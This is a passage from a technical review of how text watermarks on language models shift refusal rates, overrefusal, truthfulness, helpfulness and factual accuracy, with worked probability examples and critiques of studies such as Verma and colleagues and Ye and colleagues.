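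### Why the direction differs between models

Verma and colleagues say it is hard to predict which way a model will shift. KGW's hash does not depend on a token's meaning, so with γ = 0.25 every token, whether "sorry" or "Sure", is on the red list about three-quarters of the time over many different hashes, in every model. The shifts therefore can't be explained by a general tendency for refusal words to be red more often in some models than in others. Refusal words could be red unusually often in one model only if the same few hashes kept coming up. Red lists also couldn't explain the results for the Gumbel watermark, which has none but produced larger shifts than KGW in both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B.

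Two other explanations seem more promising. The watermark may flatten the model's probabilities, making unlikely openings more common, or a single key may favour the same openings in every conversation. Both explanations depend heavily on how much the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses.

#### What the opening decides

The evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens comes from Llama and Gemma models in 2024. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It reports that a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning strongly predicts whether its final response will be a refusal. Later passages in which the model appeared to weigh up safety had only limited influence on the outcome.

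This result leaves open whether a watermark would change refusals. It could if the first word helps determine whether the model refuses, but it may not if the prompt has already effectively determined that. Experiments that supply the opening words show that they can change the outcome, but those experiments force a particular phrase on the model, whereas a watermark only makes some phrases more likely. The effect would also depend on where the watermark starts. If a developer watermarked only the visible answer, the first reasoning token would be unaffected, and whether the model refuses might be largely determined before the watermark began.

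The opening of a response may matter less for harmless requests. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked how far the internal activations of two reasoning models pointed in a direction associated with refusal. On harmful prompts, this signal showed a clear divergence linked to unsafe behaviour. On harmless prompts, the pattern was less consistent. The refusal signal dropped noticeably around the first generated token in R1-8B but stayed comparatively stable in R1-7B. If ordinary chat models behave similarly, a watermark's effect on the first token would explain changes on harmful prompts better than changes in overrefusal. That would make Phi-3-Mini's results harder to explain, because its largest reported change was on harmless prompts.

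A watermarked model that starts to comply with a harmful request may have the information it needs to stop, but keep going anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal assessment of safety persists while it writes and becomes stronger as the text gets longer. This assessment is concentrated in the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn and is much weaker in the answer itself. It shows up clearly partway through an answer only if someone inserts those start tokens again.

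#### Flattened probabilities

On average, KGW makes a near-certain refusal somewhat less likely, and the modified Gumbel sampler has a larger effect. If refusals and answers each began with a single token, this flattening of the probabilities would make the model comply with more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, as if it had become worse at telling them apart.

Answers probably have more varied openings than refusals. An explanation of how to stop a Python process could begin with "To", "You", "First" or many other words, while a refusal is likely to begin with "I" or "Sorry". This difference matters because flattening favours options spread over many unlikely tokens. Suppose that all refusals begin with one token and that answers begin with any of 100 equally likely ones. The modified Gumbel sampler would then lower a 90% refusal rate on harmful prompts to about 65%, and a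 10% refusal rate on harmless prompts to between 6% and 7%. KGW at δ = 2 and γ = 0.25 would have a smaller effect, lowering the refusal rate to about 82% on harmful prompts and about 9% on harmless ones.

These directions match the results for Qwen2-7B, which gave more unsafe answers and fewer overrefusals, with larger changes under Gumbel. They also fit Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reasonably well, since those models had few overrefusals for watermarking to remove. This assumes that Verma and colleagues used the modified sampler, or something like it, for these tests, because the standard Gumbel sampler doesn't flatten the average probabilities.

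Flattening does not easily explain why Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers and more overrefusals. It could reduce unsafe answers if the model normally complied with most of the attack prompts, because refusal would then be the unlikely outcome that became more common. It could also raise overrefusals if the model's refusals had more varied openings than its answers. Neither condition seems likely for a model that Verma and colleagues describe as already inclined to refuse. Even if both held, a 43.5 percentage point rise in overrefusals would be hard to produce. The modified sampler shifts the probabilities in a choice between two tokens by at most about 8 points, and larger shifts require the probability to be spread over many tokens in a particular way.

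#### The same list for every first token

When a watermark uses one key and a short hash, the answer to every prompt begins with the same green list or the same Gumbel noise. If the list happens to favour the usual refusal opening, the model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones, as Phi-3-Mini did. If it favours a common way of starting an answer, the model refuses fewer of both, as Qwen2-7B did.

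This explanation accounts for large shifts more easily. If an unwatermarked model had a 20% chance of refusing each of 374 of the 680 harmless prompts and never refused the rest, it would refuse about 75 in a typical run, or 11% of the 680. With a Gumbel key that made the model choose the refusal opening whenever its probability was at least 20%, it would refuse all 374, or 55%, a rise of 44 percentage points. In the simplest case, with one refusal token and one answer token, about one key in five would do this, and the others would eliminate these refusals. Real prompts would have a range of refusal probabilities, so the change would be less abrupt, but one unlucky key could still produce a result like Phi-3-Mini's.

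This explanation also predicts that the direction of the change depends on the key. Phi-3-Mini would have no fixed tendency to become cautious when watermarked, and another key might make it less safe. The published results give two reasons to doubt that this explanation is complete.

Phi-3-Mini, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B each shifted in the same direction under both KGW and Gumbel watermarks. Qwen2.5-14B seems to be an exception, if the text is right about KGW and the trend with size holds for Gumbel. If the directions were random and independent, they would match in at least four of five models about 19% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the direction comes from the model.

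The other reason comes from the Qwen models. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 largely share a tokenizer and a chat format, so one key could produce the same or very similar lists for the first token of their answers. Yet according to the main text, KGW makes Qwen2-7B less cautious and Qwen2.5-14B more cautious. The same list could have opposite effects if the models prefer different opening words, but the simplest version of the explanation would predict a shift in the same direction.

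The shared format also makes the comparison across Qwen2.5 sizes less informative than it looks. Testing four models with one key may be closer to a single test of that key than to four independent tests of watermarking. If, by chance, the KGW list made refusals more likely and the Gumbel noise made answers more likely, the two watermarks could show opposite trends for reasons largely unrelated to size.

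Flattening and a fixed list could easily both contribute. Flattening would make most models somewhat more compliant, while the key would add a shift that could strengthen, cancel or reverse this effect. Among the seven models outside the size comparison, five became less safe and only Phi-3-Mini and perhaps Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious. This is roughly what one would expect from a common tendency with wide variation between models, but seven models are too few to establish it, especially when the direction of Qwen2.5-14B's change is in doubt.

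### What runs with several keys would show

Running both sets of prompts under 20 different keys, as suggested earlier for the Gumbel watermark, would require about 90,000 answers for each combination of model and watermark, plus a similar number from the unwatermarked model. Generating that much text would not take an unusual amount of computing for models of this size.

A clear shift in the average would suggest flattening, while wide variation between keys would suggest the fixed list. If the fixed list is responsible, keys that reduce unsafe answers should also tend to increase overrefusals. Phi-3-Mini under Gumbel would be the most informative case, because if its overrefusal rate rises by about 40 percentage points for nearly every key, neither explanation would be adequate in its simple form.

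Twenty keys would be enough to detect the larger effects. If the shift varied between keys with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 20 keys would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. An average change of 14 points would then be clearly distinguishable from zero, but a change of 7 points only barely. For KGW, several runs with each key would help to separate the effect of the key from sampling variation. Repeating a key with the standard Gumbel sampler would add no information, because the answers would be identical.

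A further condition could test the role of the opening by leaving the first ten tokens unwatermarked and watermarking the rest. If the changes in refusal disappeared, watermarking the opening would be the cause, whether through flattening or a fixed list. If they persisted, the watermark would have to be acting later, perhaps by making the model abandon a refusal it had begun or start refusing partway through an answer.

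Verma and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with the key and settings from the original runs could also work out, without generating new answers, which opening tokens KGW or the Gumbel noise favoured for each model. This would show whether refusal openings were favoured in Phi-3-Mini and disfavoured in Qwen2-7B.

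## Truthfulness and helpfulness, and whether the loss is only a loss of fluency

A watermarked model that agrees to answer a question can still answer it badly. The answer may be false, it may not do what the user asked, or it may just be clumsy. Researchers measure these failures separately. Truthfulness here means not repeating common falsehoods, and helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Fluency is how natural a text looks to a language model, usually measured by perplexity:

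perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 8 means that the tokens were about as surprising, on average, as draws from eight equally likely options. "People use only ten percent of their brains" should have a low perplexity because so many people have written it, but it is false. "I have no comment" is fluent and contains no falsehood, but it rarely helps anyone.

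KGW tends to raise perplexity because it promotes tokens to which the model had assigned lower probabilities. Verma and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) conclude that watermarking damages alignment directly, and not as a by-product of higher perplexity. If they are right, developers cannot treat the loss as only a problem of style.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2022) is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Verma and colleagues put these questions to their four main models at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4o-Mini compared each answer with lists of correct and incorrect reference answers and scored it from 0 to 5. Both watermarks lowered the average score of all four models, and KGW lowered it more than Gumbel did. The paper plots the scores but does not give the size of the losses in numbers.

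Small differences in score could arise by chance. If the score on each question varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two unwatermarked runs' averages over 817 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. A loss of 0.05 could therefore easily be due to sampling, but a loss of 0.2 would be hard to explain that way.

Truthfulness fell in all four models, while refusals rose in some and fell in others. If the Gumbel losses came only from an unlucky key, each model would be about as likely to gain truthfulness as to lose it, and all four would lose it only 6% of the time. The shared drop therefore favours the other explanation for the Gumbel results, that the sampler flattens the model's probabilities.

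Flattening doesn't always make a model less truthful, though. Suppose a model answers a question truthfully 30% of the time and with a popular misconception the other 70%. The modified Gumbel sampler would raise the truthful share to about 36% if the choice came down to a single token. It would lower the share on a question that the model usually gets right. A fall in the average truthfulness score would mean that these models usually answer correctly, or that the judge took points off for something other than falsehood.

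Under the scoring instructions, the average score can fall even if the model gives no more false answers. A score of 0 covers answers that are "completely false or nonsensical", so garbled text scores the same as a fluent false answer. Scores of 4 and 5 both describe true answers and differ only in precision. An average loss of 0.2 points could therefore mean that 4% of answers went from fully correct to completely false, or that 20% became slightly vaguer and none became false. The instructions also don't say how to score a response that doesn't commit to an answer, which matters for a model like Phi-3-Mini that refuses more when watermarked.

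The benchmark tests well-known misconceptions, so it reveals little about obscure facts or about the problem Ye and colleagues describe, where a model gets a date wrong even though the prompt contains the right one. Its questions have also been public for years. If a model has memorised a good answer, it will give that answer's tokens high probabilities, and a watermark can do little to change them.

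Verma and colleagues argue against the idea that the losses came from questions with only one way to word a correct answer. Their example is "Which animals can add numbers as well as humans?", which allows many truthful answers but still scored lower under watermarking. This is less surprising than they suggest, because a question with many possible answers gives KGW more opportunities to change what the model writes. One question also can't show where most of the loss came from.

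Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became substantially less truthful, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their unwatermarked scores. Any loss was again larger under KGW. In the separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models scored higher, but Verma and colleagues report that watermarking lowered scores at every size. The two findings on the 14B model are consistent only if its loss was very small.

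Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both watermarks, but its truthfulness hardly changed. A general decline in writing quality should have affected both safety and truthfulness. The result would make more sense if the model's probabilities strongly favored its factual answers but were more evenly split between refusing and complying.

### Helpfulness as the watermark gets stronger

Verma and colleagues measured overall answer quality on 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives. Both watermarks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average reward, KGW more than Gumbel. The loss became appreciable above a temperature of about 0.6. The gap between watermarked and unwatermarked answers narrowed as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2, both for this model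 and for Phi-3-Mini.

Typical deployments run at a temperature of about 0.7, so ordinary use falls within the range where losses are visible. But the benefit of a low temperature under KGW depends on whether the software adds the green bonus before or after it divides the logits by the temperature. In the earlier example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, where only the second is green and δ is 2, the second token has a probability of 12% without a watermark at a temperature of 0.5. If the software divides first and then adds the bonus, this rises to 50%. If it adds the bonus first, the division magnifies the bonus and the probability rises to 88%. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect quality could therefore get much less protection than the published curves suggest.

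Verma and colleagues also varied δ directly on the Llama model. The reward fell steadily as δ rose, while the unwatermarked model's score stayed level. This is better evidence that KGW causes the loss than a comparison at one setting, because random variation between runs would be unlikely to produce a steady decline. The Gumbel watermark has no equivalent of δ, so they used temperature to control its strength indirectly. That comparison is harder to interpret because temperature also changes the unwatermarked text.

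A fall in reward can have several causes. HH-RLHF contains both harmful and ordinary requests, so the score could fall because the model complied when it should have refused, refused when it should have complied, or responded appropriately but in awkward prose. The reward model's training text also had no watermarks. Verma and colleagues argue that the scores remain valid because watermarked text has the same basic language structures. This is reasonable for text that reads normally, but the reward model may still give some answers lower scores partly because of odd wording, in which case some of the measured loss of helpfulness is a loss of fluency.

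### Older results on instruction following and other tasks

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest drops in helpfulness. It tested four watermarks of the KGW family on Llama2-7B-chat and InternLM-7B, giving each model 805 instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection. GPT-4 then compared each answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with the two presented in random order. Watermarking reduced Llama2's win rate from 54.7% to between 0.2% and 1.1%, and InternLM's from 21.5% to between 0.3% and 0.8%.

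GPT-4 was probably reacting to more than small flaws. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a fall in win rate from 54.7% to 0.6% takes a model from 0.2 ahead to 5.1 behind, which is a very large drop in quality. Three human annotators also agreed with GPT-4 fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The published example supports this reading. A user asks for actors who started on Broadway, and the unwatermarked model lists Hugh Jackman, Audra McDonald and Idina Menzel. The watermarked model begins "There is a very successful list actors who started in Broadway". This opening is both ungrammatical and unhelpful, so the example doesn't show whether either kind of loss can occur without the other.

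The watermarks in this test were also very strong. Tu and colleagues tuned each one until the detector caught about 95% of texts, averaged over nine tasks, at a z-score threshold of 4. Some of those tasks have reference answers of only one to three words, but with γ = 0.25, a text needs at least six tokens to pass that threshold even if every token is green. For the detector to catch many short answers, the watermark has to make nearly every token green. Tu and colleagues used the same settings on the longer AlpacaFarm answers, where the detector caught at least 99.4% of Llama2's texts. A developer who only needed to mark answers of a few hundred tokens could use a far weaker watermark.

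Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, make a similar criticism, faulting Tu and colleagues for not choosing the least harmful of the many combinations of γ and δ that give the same detection rate. They tested three watermarks on LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and OPT 6.8B: KGW, EWD (which embeds the watermark as KGW does but uses a different detector) and SIR (which chooses the green list from the meaning of the preceding text). For each model and watermark, they picked the combination that raised perplexity least. The main results use a moderate strength, at which the detector catches 75% of 50-token texts with a 1% false-positive rate.

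To compare tasks, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

normalised score = (score with watermark − chance score) / (score without watermark − chance score)

| Task | Typical loss in normalised score |
|---|---|
| Classification with a fixed set of labels | 10–20% under KGW and EWD, 30% or more for some models under SIR |
| Multiple choice | 5–10% |
| Short answers about a passage | Up to 10% on SQuAD, up to 15% on DROP |
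| Translation | 5–10% under KGW and EWD, up to 15% under SIR |

On a yes-or-no task where guessing scores 50% and the unwatermarked model scores 80%, losing 10–20% of the margin above guessing would leave the watermarked model at 74–77%. That loss is noticeable but far smaller than the near-total collapse on AlpacaFarm.

The watermark's effect on classification depends heavily on the key, which the averages don't show. Every prompt ends in the same token, such as the last one of "Answer:", so for a given key the label always gets the same green list. Ajith and colleagues worked out the accuracy for every way of dividing the labels between green and red. For OPT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about 19% of keys reduced the model to guessing. That is the probability that one particular label is green and the other is red when γ is 0.25. This is the fixed-list effect proposed above to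 explain shifts in refusals. The result makes that explanation more plausible, although choosing between "yes" and "no" is much simpler than deciding how to open a refusal.

LLaMA 7B and OPT both lost accuracy in this study, although neither had gone through alignment training. A watermark can therefore damage abilities that alignment training did not create. The losses that Verma and colleagues measured may include the same general damage, even if watermarking also harms refusals and truthfulness in other ways.

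The newer WaterSearch method reduces the damage to instruction following but leaves much of it in place. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, write an answer in short chunks. For each chunk, the program generates one unwatermarked version and four watermarked ones with different random seeds. It then keeps the version with the best combination of similarity to the unwatermarked text and share of green tokens:

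q = α · similarity + (1 − α) · green share

where α sets the balance between them. The detector doesn't know which seed produced a chunk, so it tries them all, allows for the extra chances of a false alarm, and combines the evidence from all chunks.

On Qwen2.5-7B at a 95% detection rate, WaterSearch raised the AlpacaFarm score from 13.3 to 27.7 for the "hard" KGW watermark, which bans red tokens outright, and from 6.4 to 11.1 for the ordinary version. On Llama2, the best score with WaterSearch was 5.0, compared with the 54.7 that Tu and colleagues measured without a watermark. The Llama2 and InternLM scores without WaterSearch match those of Tu and colleagues to the decimal, so only the Qwen results are clearly new evidence of how much the older watermarks lower the score. It is also a little odd that three of the four Llama2 scores with WaterSearch are exactly 4.5, since they come from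 different watermarks.

A ban on red tokens can make the correct answer to a short factual question impossible to write. On Copen, a test of knowledge about concepts with answers of one or two words, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.5 under the hard watermark and 41.0 under ordinary KGW. With WaterSearch, the hard watermark's score rose to 37.8. Many of the wrong answers evidently came from the hash banning the necessary word rather than from a lack of knowledge in the model, and WaterSearch gave the model more chances to write that word by trying other seeds.

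### Choosing the most fluent answer

Verma and colleagues' main test of the fluency explanation is to generate several watermarked answers to each prompt and return the one with the lowest perplexity. If clumsy wording were the problem, this should recover much of the lost quality.

Choosing an answer this way recovered none of the lost reward on Llama-3.1-8B under KGW, and only a little under Gumbel. On Qwen2.5-14B, it brought a modest improvement that soon levelled off as the number of answers grew. Truthfulness didn't improve. Under Gumbel, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B still gave more unsafe answers than they did without a watermark. Choosing the answer that a reward model scored highest did recover the losses, and the benefit kept growing with more answers.

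This is good evidence that developers can't repair a watermarked model by selecting for perplexity, but weaker evidence about what caused the damage.

Choosing the most fluent of four answers may not have made the text much more fluent. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the surprise of each token, −log p, varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. The average surprise of an answer then has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so choosing the best of four would lower it by about 0.15, which reduces perplexity by 14%. Watermarks can raise perplexity by far more. In Ye and colleagues' tests on a different task, KGW raised it from 1.45 to 3.01 at a strength where the detector caught only half the texts, and to 12.98 where it caught 90%. If the increase in Verma and colleagues' tests was anywhere near as large, even the most fluent of four answers would still have been much less fluent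 than ordinary text, and the experiment would have tested a small improvement in fluency rather than its full recovery.

Answers that differ in kind, such as a refusal and an essay, would vary more in perplexity. But the set phrases of a refusal are highly predictable, so a rule that selects for low perplexity may favour refusals, whatever the request. This could explain why Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests when Verma and colleagues selected answers by perplexity under KGW. The selection rule would have changed the models' behaviour independently of the watermark. For Qwen2-7B, this would also resolve the conflict with the main results noted earlier.

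Perplexity is also a poor measure of quality in ordinary text. Tu and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for relying on it, because it doesn't match human preferences. Repetitive text can have very low perplexity, and a surprising but apt phrase raises it. One check would be to select unwatermarked answers by lowest perplexity too. If that also fails to raise reward or truthfulness, the failure under KGW is weak evidence about watermarks in particular.

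Ye and colleagues separate fluency from accuracy better, at least for facts stated in the prompt. With KGW at a 90% detection rate, they added DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers. Perplexity fell from 12.98 to 2.84, but the net loss in factual accuracy fell only from 12.9% to 9.6%. Another method, DeCoRe, left perplexity at 6.74 but reduced the factual loss to 3.2%, so the more fluent text contained more errors. Both methods aim to make models more accurate, so the test doesn't fully isolate fluency, but it does show that a watermarked model can regain most of its fluency and still get many facts wrong.

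The loss therefore seems to involve more than fluency. Phi-3-Mini's much higher refusal rate under Gumbel is hard to describe as a loss of fluency, and Gemma-27B became less safe without becoming noticeably less truthful. Perplexity selection can't establish whether watermarks affect alignment more than they affect reading comprehension or translation.

### Comparing a watermark with ordinary randomness

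Raising the temperature far enough also makes an unwatermarked model less reliable. KGW and the modified Gumbel sampler both raise the chance of sampling unlikely tokens, so they might affect truthfulness and helpfulness in the same way as any other source of extra randomness. To test this, researchers could raise the unwatermarked model's temperature until its text had the same perplexity as the watermarked text, then compare truthfulness, reward and refusals between the two. They would need to calculate both perplexities using the original model at a temperature of 1.

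Raising the temperature only approximates the effect of KGW. A temperature of 1.27 lowers a 90% refusal rate to about 85%, as KGW did in the earlier example, but it raises a 0.1% compliance rate to about 0.43%, compared with 0.20% under KGW. The size of KGW's bonus limits how far it can shift the odds. A higher temperature has no such limit and increases the odds of the rarest tokens by the largest factor. Raising the unwatermarked model's temperature to match perplexity could therefore make it look worse than it should on rare but serious failures.

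A closer match for KGW would keep the bonus but draw a new random green list at every token, without a key. No detector could find this "watermark", because nobody could rebuild the lists. It would flatten the probabilities just as KGW does on average, but it wouldn't give every answer the same list for its first token. If it caused the same losses as KGW, flattening would be enough to explain them. If KGW did more damage, or shifted some models in the opposite direction, the difference would have to come from the key and the repeated lists.

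Verma and colleagues do not report comparing watermarked text with unwatermarked text that has the same amount of extra randomness. Ye and colleagues run the watermarked and unwatermarked versions at the same temperature, 0.7, which isolates the effect of adding a watermark but does not explain why it occurs. It is unclear whether anyone else has run the comparison with matched randomness.

Verma and colleagues' existing data could allow a rough comparison of watermarked and unwatermarked answers that are equally random. They measured reward with and without watermarks at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their KGW answers at 0.8, for example, might be about as random as their unwatermarked answers at 1.0, and perplexity would show which pair of temperatures matches best. If the matched answers received similar rewards, developers could offset much of the loss by lowering the temperature,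 but this would also reduce the text's entropy and make the watermark harder to detect.

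## Factual errors in names, dates and numbers

Most words in an answer have acceptable substitutes, such as "session" for "meeting", so a watermark can often change them without harming the reader. Changing a date or a dose, however, introduces an error. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a model reports a patient's blood sugar from a passage in the prompt. Without a watermark, it correctly gives a fasting range of 145–162 mg/dL, a peak of 210 and a night-time low of 78. With a watermark, it gives 145–160, 200–210 and "around 73". Both answers read well, so a user would have to check the passage to notice the errors.

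Exact facts also tend to span several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole fact wrong. If a model gets each token of a five-token case number right 99% of the time, it gets the whole number right about 95% of the time. If a watermark lowers the accuracy on each token to 97%, the model gets the whole number right only about 86% of the time.

### Attributing an error to the watermark

Numbers change easily when a model writes open-ended text. In *SoK*, a review of whether watermarks are ready for deployment, Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B the start of a market report that stops just before stating the Nasdaq's weekly fall. The unwatermarked model wrote that the Nasdaq fell 0.7% and that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.5%. With the KGW watermark, the fall stayed at 0.7% but the growth rate became 3.5%. With five other watermarks, the fall ranged from 0.6% to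 1.4% and the growth rate from 1% to 3.3%. With a seventh, the model gave no figures.

Dang and colleagues treat these changes as a serious risk for financial and scientific writing. But the example can't show that a watermark reduced accuracy, because the prompt contained neither number. The model made up the original figures too, and a second unwatermarked run would probably have produced different ones.

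To show that, researchers need a known correct answer and an unwatermarked answer to compare with. Ye and colleagues have both. A watermarking hallucination, as they define it, is an answer that is right without the watermark and wrong with it. Their main measure, the net factual accuracy decrease, subtracts the opposite changes:

Δfact = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / number of questions

Δfact is the unwatermarked model's accuracy minus the watermarked model's. With a scheme called Unbiased Watermark, for example, 71 of 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong and 35 changed from wrong to right. The rate of watermarking hallucinations was therefore 7.1%, but Δfact was 3.6 percentage points. Δfact is the better measure of the harm because it allows for ordinary variation between runs.

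Chance also affects Δfact. If the pairs of answers vary independently, a difference based on these 106 changed answers has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so its 95% confidence interval should run from roughly 1.6% to 5.6%. Ye and colleagues report an interval of only 3.1% to 3.9%, which is probably too narrow. For TextSeal, with nearly the same counts (77 and 38), they report 1.8% to 5.8%, about the expected width. Differences of one or two percentage points between watermarks in their results may therefore be due to chance.

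### Results when the prompt contains the answer

The main test has 1,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The questions cover four types of fact, with 250 on each: numbers, identifiers such as names and codes, dates and times, and descriptive facts such as "relatively minor". An answer counts as wrong if it changes a fact, contradicts the passage or leaves out something the question asked for. For the first three types, Ye and colleagues used rules to match answers to the passage where they could, allowing for harmless differences in format. They annotated descriptive facts and checked a sample by hand.

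Two of the six watermarks are KGW and the Gumbel watermark (Gumbel-Max in the paper). SWEET is a version of KGW that skips tokens that are easy for the model to predict. DiPmark uses a keyed shuffle of the vocabulary to reweight the probabilities while preserving the distribution on average. GumbelSoft adds randomness to the Gumbel watermark so that the same prompt can produce different answers. The sixth is a tournament scheme in the style of SynthID-Text. Ye and colleagues did not test any company's live system, although the paper's title refers to production watermarking.

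The table gives Δfact for Llama 3.1 8B, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.1% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| SWEET | 2.3% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| DiPmark | 0.7% | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| SynthID-style | 0.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% |

At 90% detection, the model lost a net 129 correct answers in 1,000 under KGW and 27 under the SynthID-style scheme. Strengthening KGW to raise its detection rate from 50% to 90% made the loss six times as large. Under KGW, the loss was larger for numbers and dates than for identifiers and descriptive facts. The smaller loss for descriptive facts makes sense, because a model can often word them in several ways.

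Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave very similar results. At 90% detection, their KGW losses were 14.4% and 13.7%, and for every other watermark, all three models were within 0.8 points of one another. This is closer than expected, since chance alone should typically separate two models by about a point. Averaging each figure over several runs could explain both the close agreement and the narrow interval above, but the paper doesn't mention any averaging.

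The KGW losses are probably larger than they would be in a typical chatbot, because answers copied from a passage are unusually predictable. Gu, Wang and colleagues write in *Invisible Entropy* that when a model has few plausible next tokens, it is hard to favour green ones without disrupting the text. In Ye and colleagues' test, KGW strong enough to reach 90% detection raised perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98. In Dang and colleagues' news continuations, where the model had more freedom, KGW raised Llama-2's perplexity only from 3.61 to 4.46.

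### How a correct token loses its lead

Ye and colleagues describe how secure a fact is by the lead of the correct token over its strongest rival:

lead = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

In the example of the May 12 meeting, "21" would fit the sentence just as well as "12". If these are the only two candidates and "12" leads by 3 logits, the model writes the correct date 95.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.

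With KGW at δ = 2, if "21" is green and the correct token "12" is red, the lead of "12" falls from 3 to 1 and the model is right only 73.1% of the time. If the colours are reversed, the lead rises to 5 and the model is right 99.3% of the time. As with a near-certain refusal, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Averaged over green lists with γ = 0.25, accuracy falls to 91.9%, so the error rate rises from 4.7% to 8.1%. With δ = 5, the error rate would be about 19.5%, because a green rival could then score higher than a red correct token. If an answer needs three such facts, the chance of getting them all right falls from 86% to 78% even at δ = 2.

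SWEET lost slightly more accuracy than KGW, even though it doesn't watermark predictable tokens. Ye and colleagues measured the entropy at tokens that carried facts and found that many were above the threshold at which SWEET starts to add its bonus. A model can be unsure of a date even when the passage determines what it should be. SWEET also has fewer tokens in which to place its signal, so it probably needed a larger bonus on those tokens to reach the same detection rate.

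The settings used for both versions may also have made it easier for the watermark to replace correct facts with wrong ones. Ye and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which divides a token's positive logit by 1.1 if the token has already appeared. They also stopped the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open-weight models, both rules count the prompt by default. If they did here, a correct date with a logit of 20 would lose 1.8 because it appeared in the passage, nearly as much as a KGW bonus of 2, while a wrong date that didn't appear there would lose nothing. The unwatermarked model would face the same penalty, so the comparison is still fair, but the watermark would have a smaller lead to overcome than without these rules.

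### How earlier words affect later facts

A watermark can also cause an error before the model reaches the date. Ye and colleagues suggest that writing "session" instead of "meeting" makes the model rely less on the passage. If this cut the lead of "12" from 3 to 2, a green "21" would have an even chance against a red "12". The two effects add up:

change in score = effect of the watermark on this token + effect of the changed earlier text

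To measure the second effect, they looked at attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token influences the model's next step. They added up the weight on the tokens in the passage that contain the relevant fact, such as "May 12":

α_t = Σ_j A_t(j), over every position j that holds part of the fact

where A_t(j) is the weight on position j when the model writes token t. They watermarked the ordinary words in an answer but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. Any change in α_t at that point had to come from the earlier text. Attention to the fact fell under all six watermarks, and it fell further when the earlier text was easier to detect as watermarked.

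They then asked three questions about the same passage and moved one of them from first place to second and third. With a watermark, the model attended less to the relevant fact when it answered that question later. Without one, the question's position made much less difference. Errors under KGW followed a similar pattern. The loss from watermarking the fact itself stayed fairly steady through the answer, while the loss that remained when the fact was not watermarked kept growing and became the larger of the two after about 70 tokens.

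The experiment separates the two effects well, but it doesn't show that lower attention causes the errors. The measure combines attention weights from every layer, many of which may be unrelated to copying facts. Ye and colleagues don't treat it as a full explanation. Any unusual text might have a similar effect, and the paper has no comparison with unwatermarked text that is equally random.

*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) provides some more direct evidence that early wording matters. The study tested watermarks on medical questions, and in one experiment the researchers supplied the beginning of an answer. When this opening pointed towards a wrong diagnosis that the unwatermarked model would normally reject, watermarking lowered accuracy by 14 to 25 percentage points. Watermarked models also made less use of openings that hinted at the right diagnosis. This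 experiment covered only three questions and two watermarks.

Rieff and colleagues also applied KGW to four reasoning models. When they watermarked both the reasoning and the final answer, the models used medical terms less precisely and kept returning to points they had already settled. At δ = 5, total output grew by 36% to 69%. When they watermarked only the final answer, quality matched that of the unwatermarked models on every measure. This fits the idea that most of the damage happens while the model is working out what to say, although there may also be few word choices for a watermark to change when the final answer restates finished reasoning.

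### Medical text

Ye and colleagues mostly test whether a model can copy a fact correctly. In medical writing, a model often has to recall facts from training instead of copying them from the prompt. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025), in *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, studied this mainly with Meditron-7B, a medical version of Llama 2. They tested KGW, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-edit (Kuditipudi et al.) while the model continued health articles, answered health questions and summarised questions from patients.

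GPT-4o scored each text from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy. For summaries, completeness took the place of relevance. Hastuti and colleagues then combined the three into a Factuality-Weighted Score:

score = 0.4 · (relevance + factual accuracy) + 0.2 · coherence

Six people, including two medical practitioners, rated a sample of answers to health questions produced with and without KGW. Their combined scores correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's. For factual accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.61, the lowest of the three parts, so GPT-4o was least reliable as a judge of the measure that matters most here.

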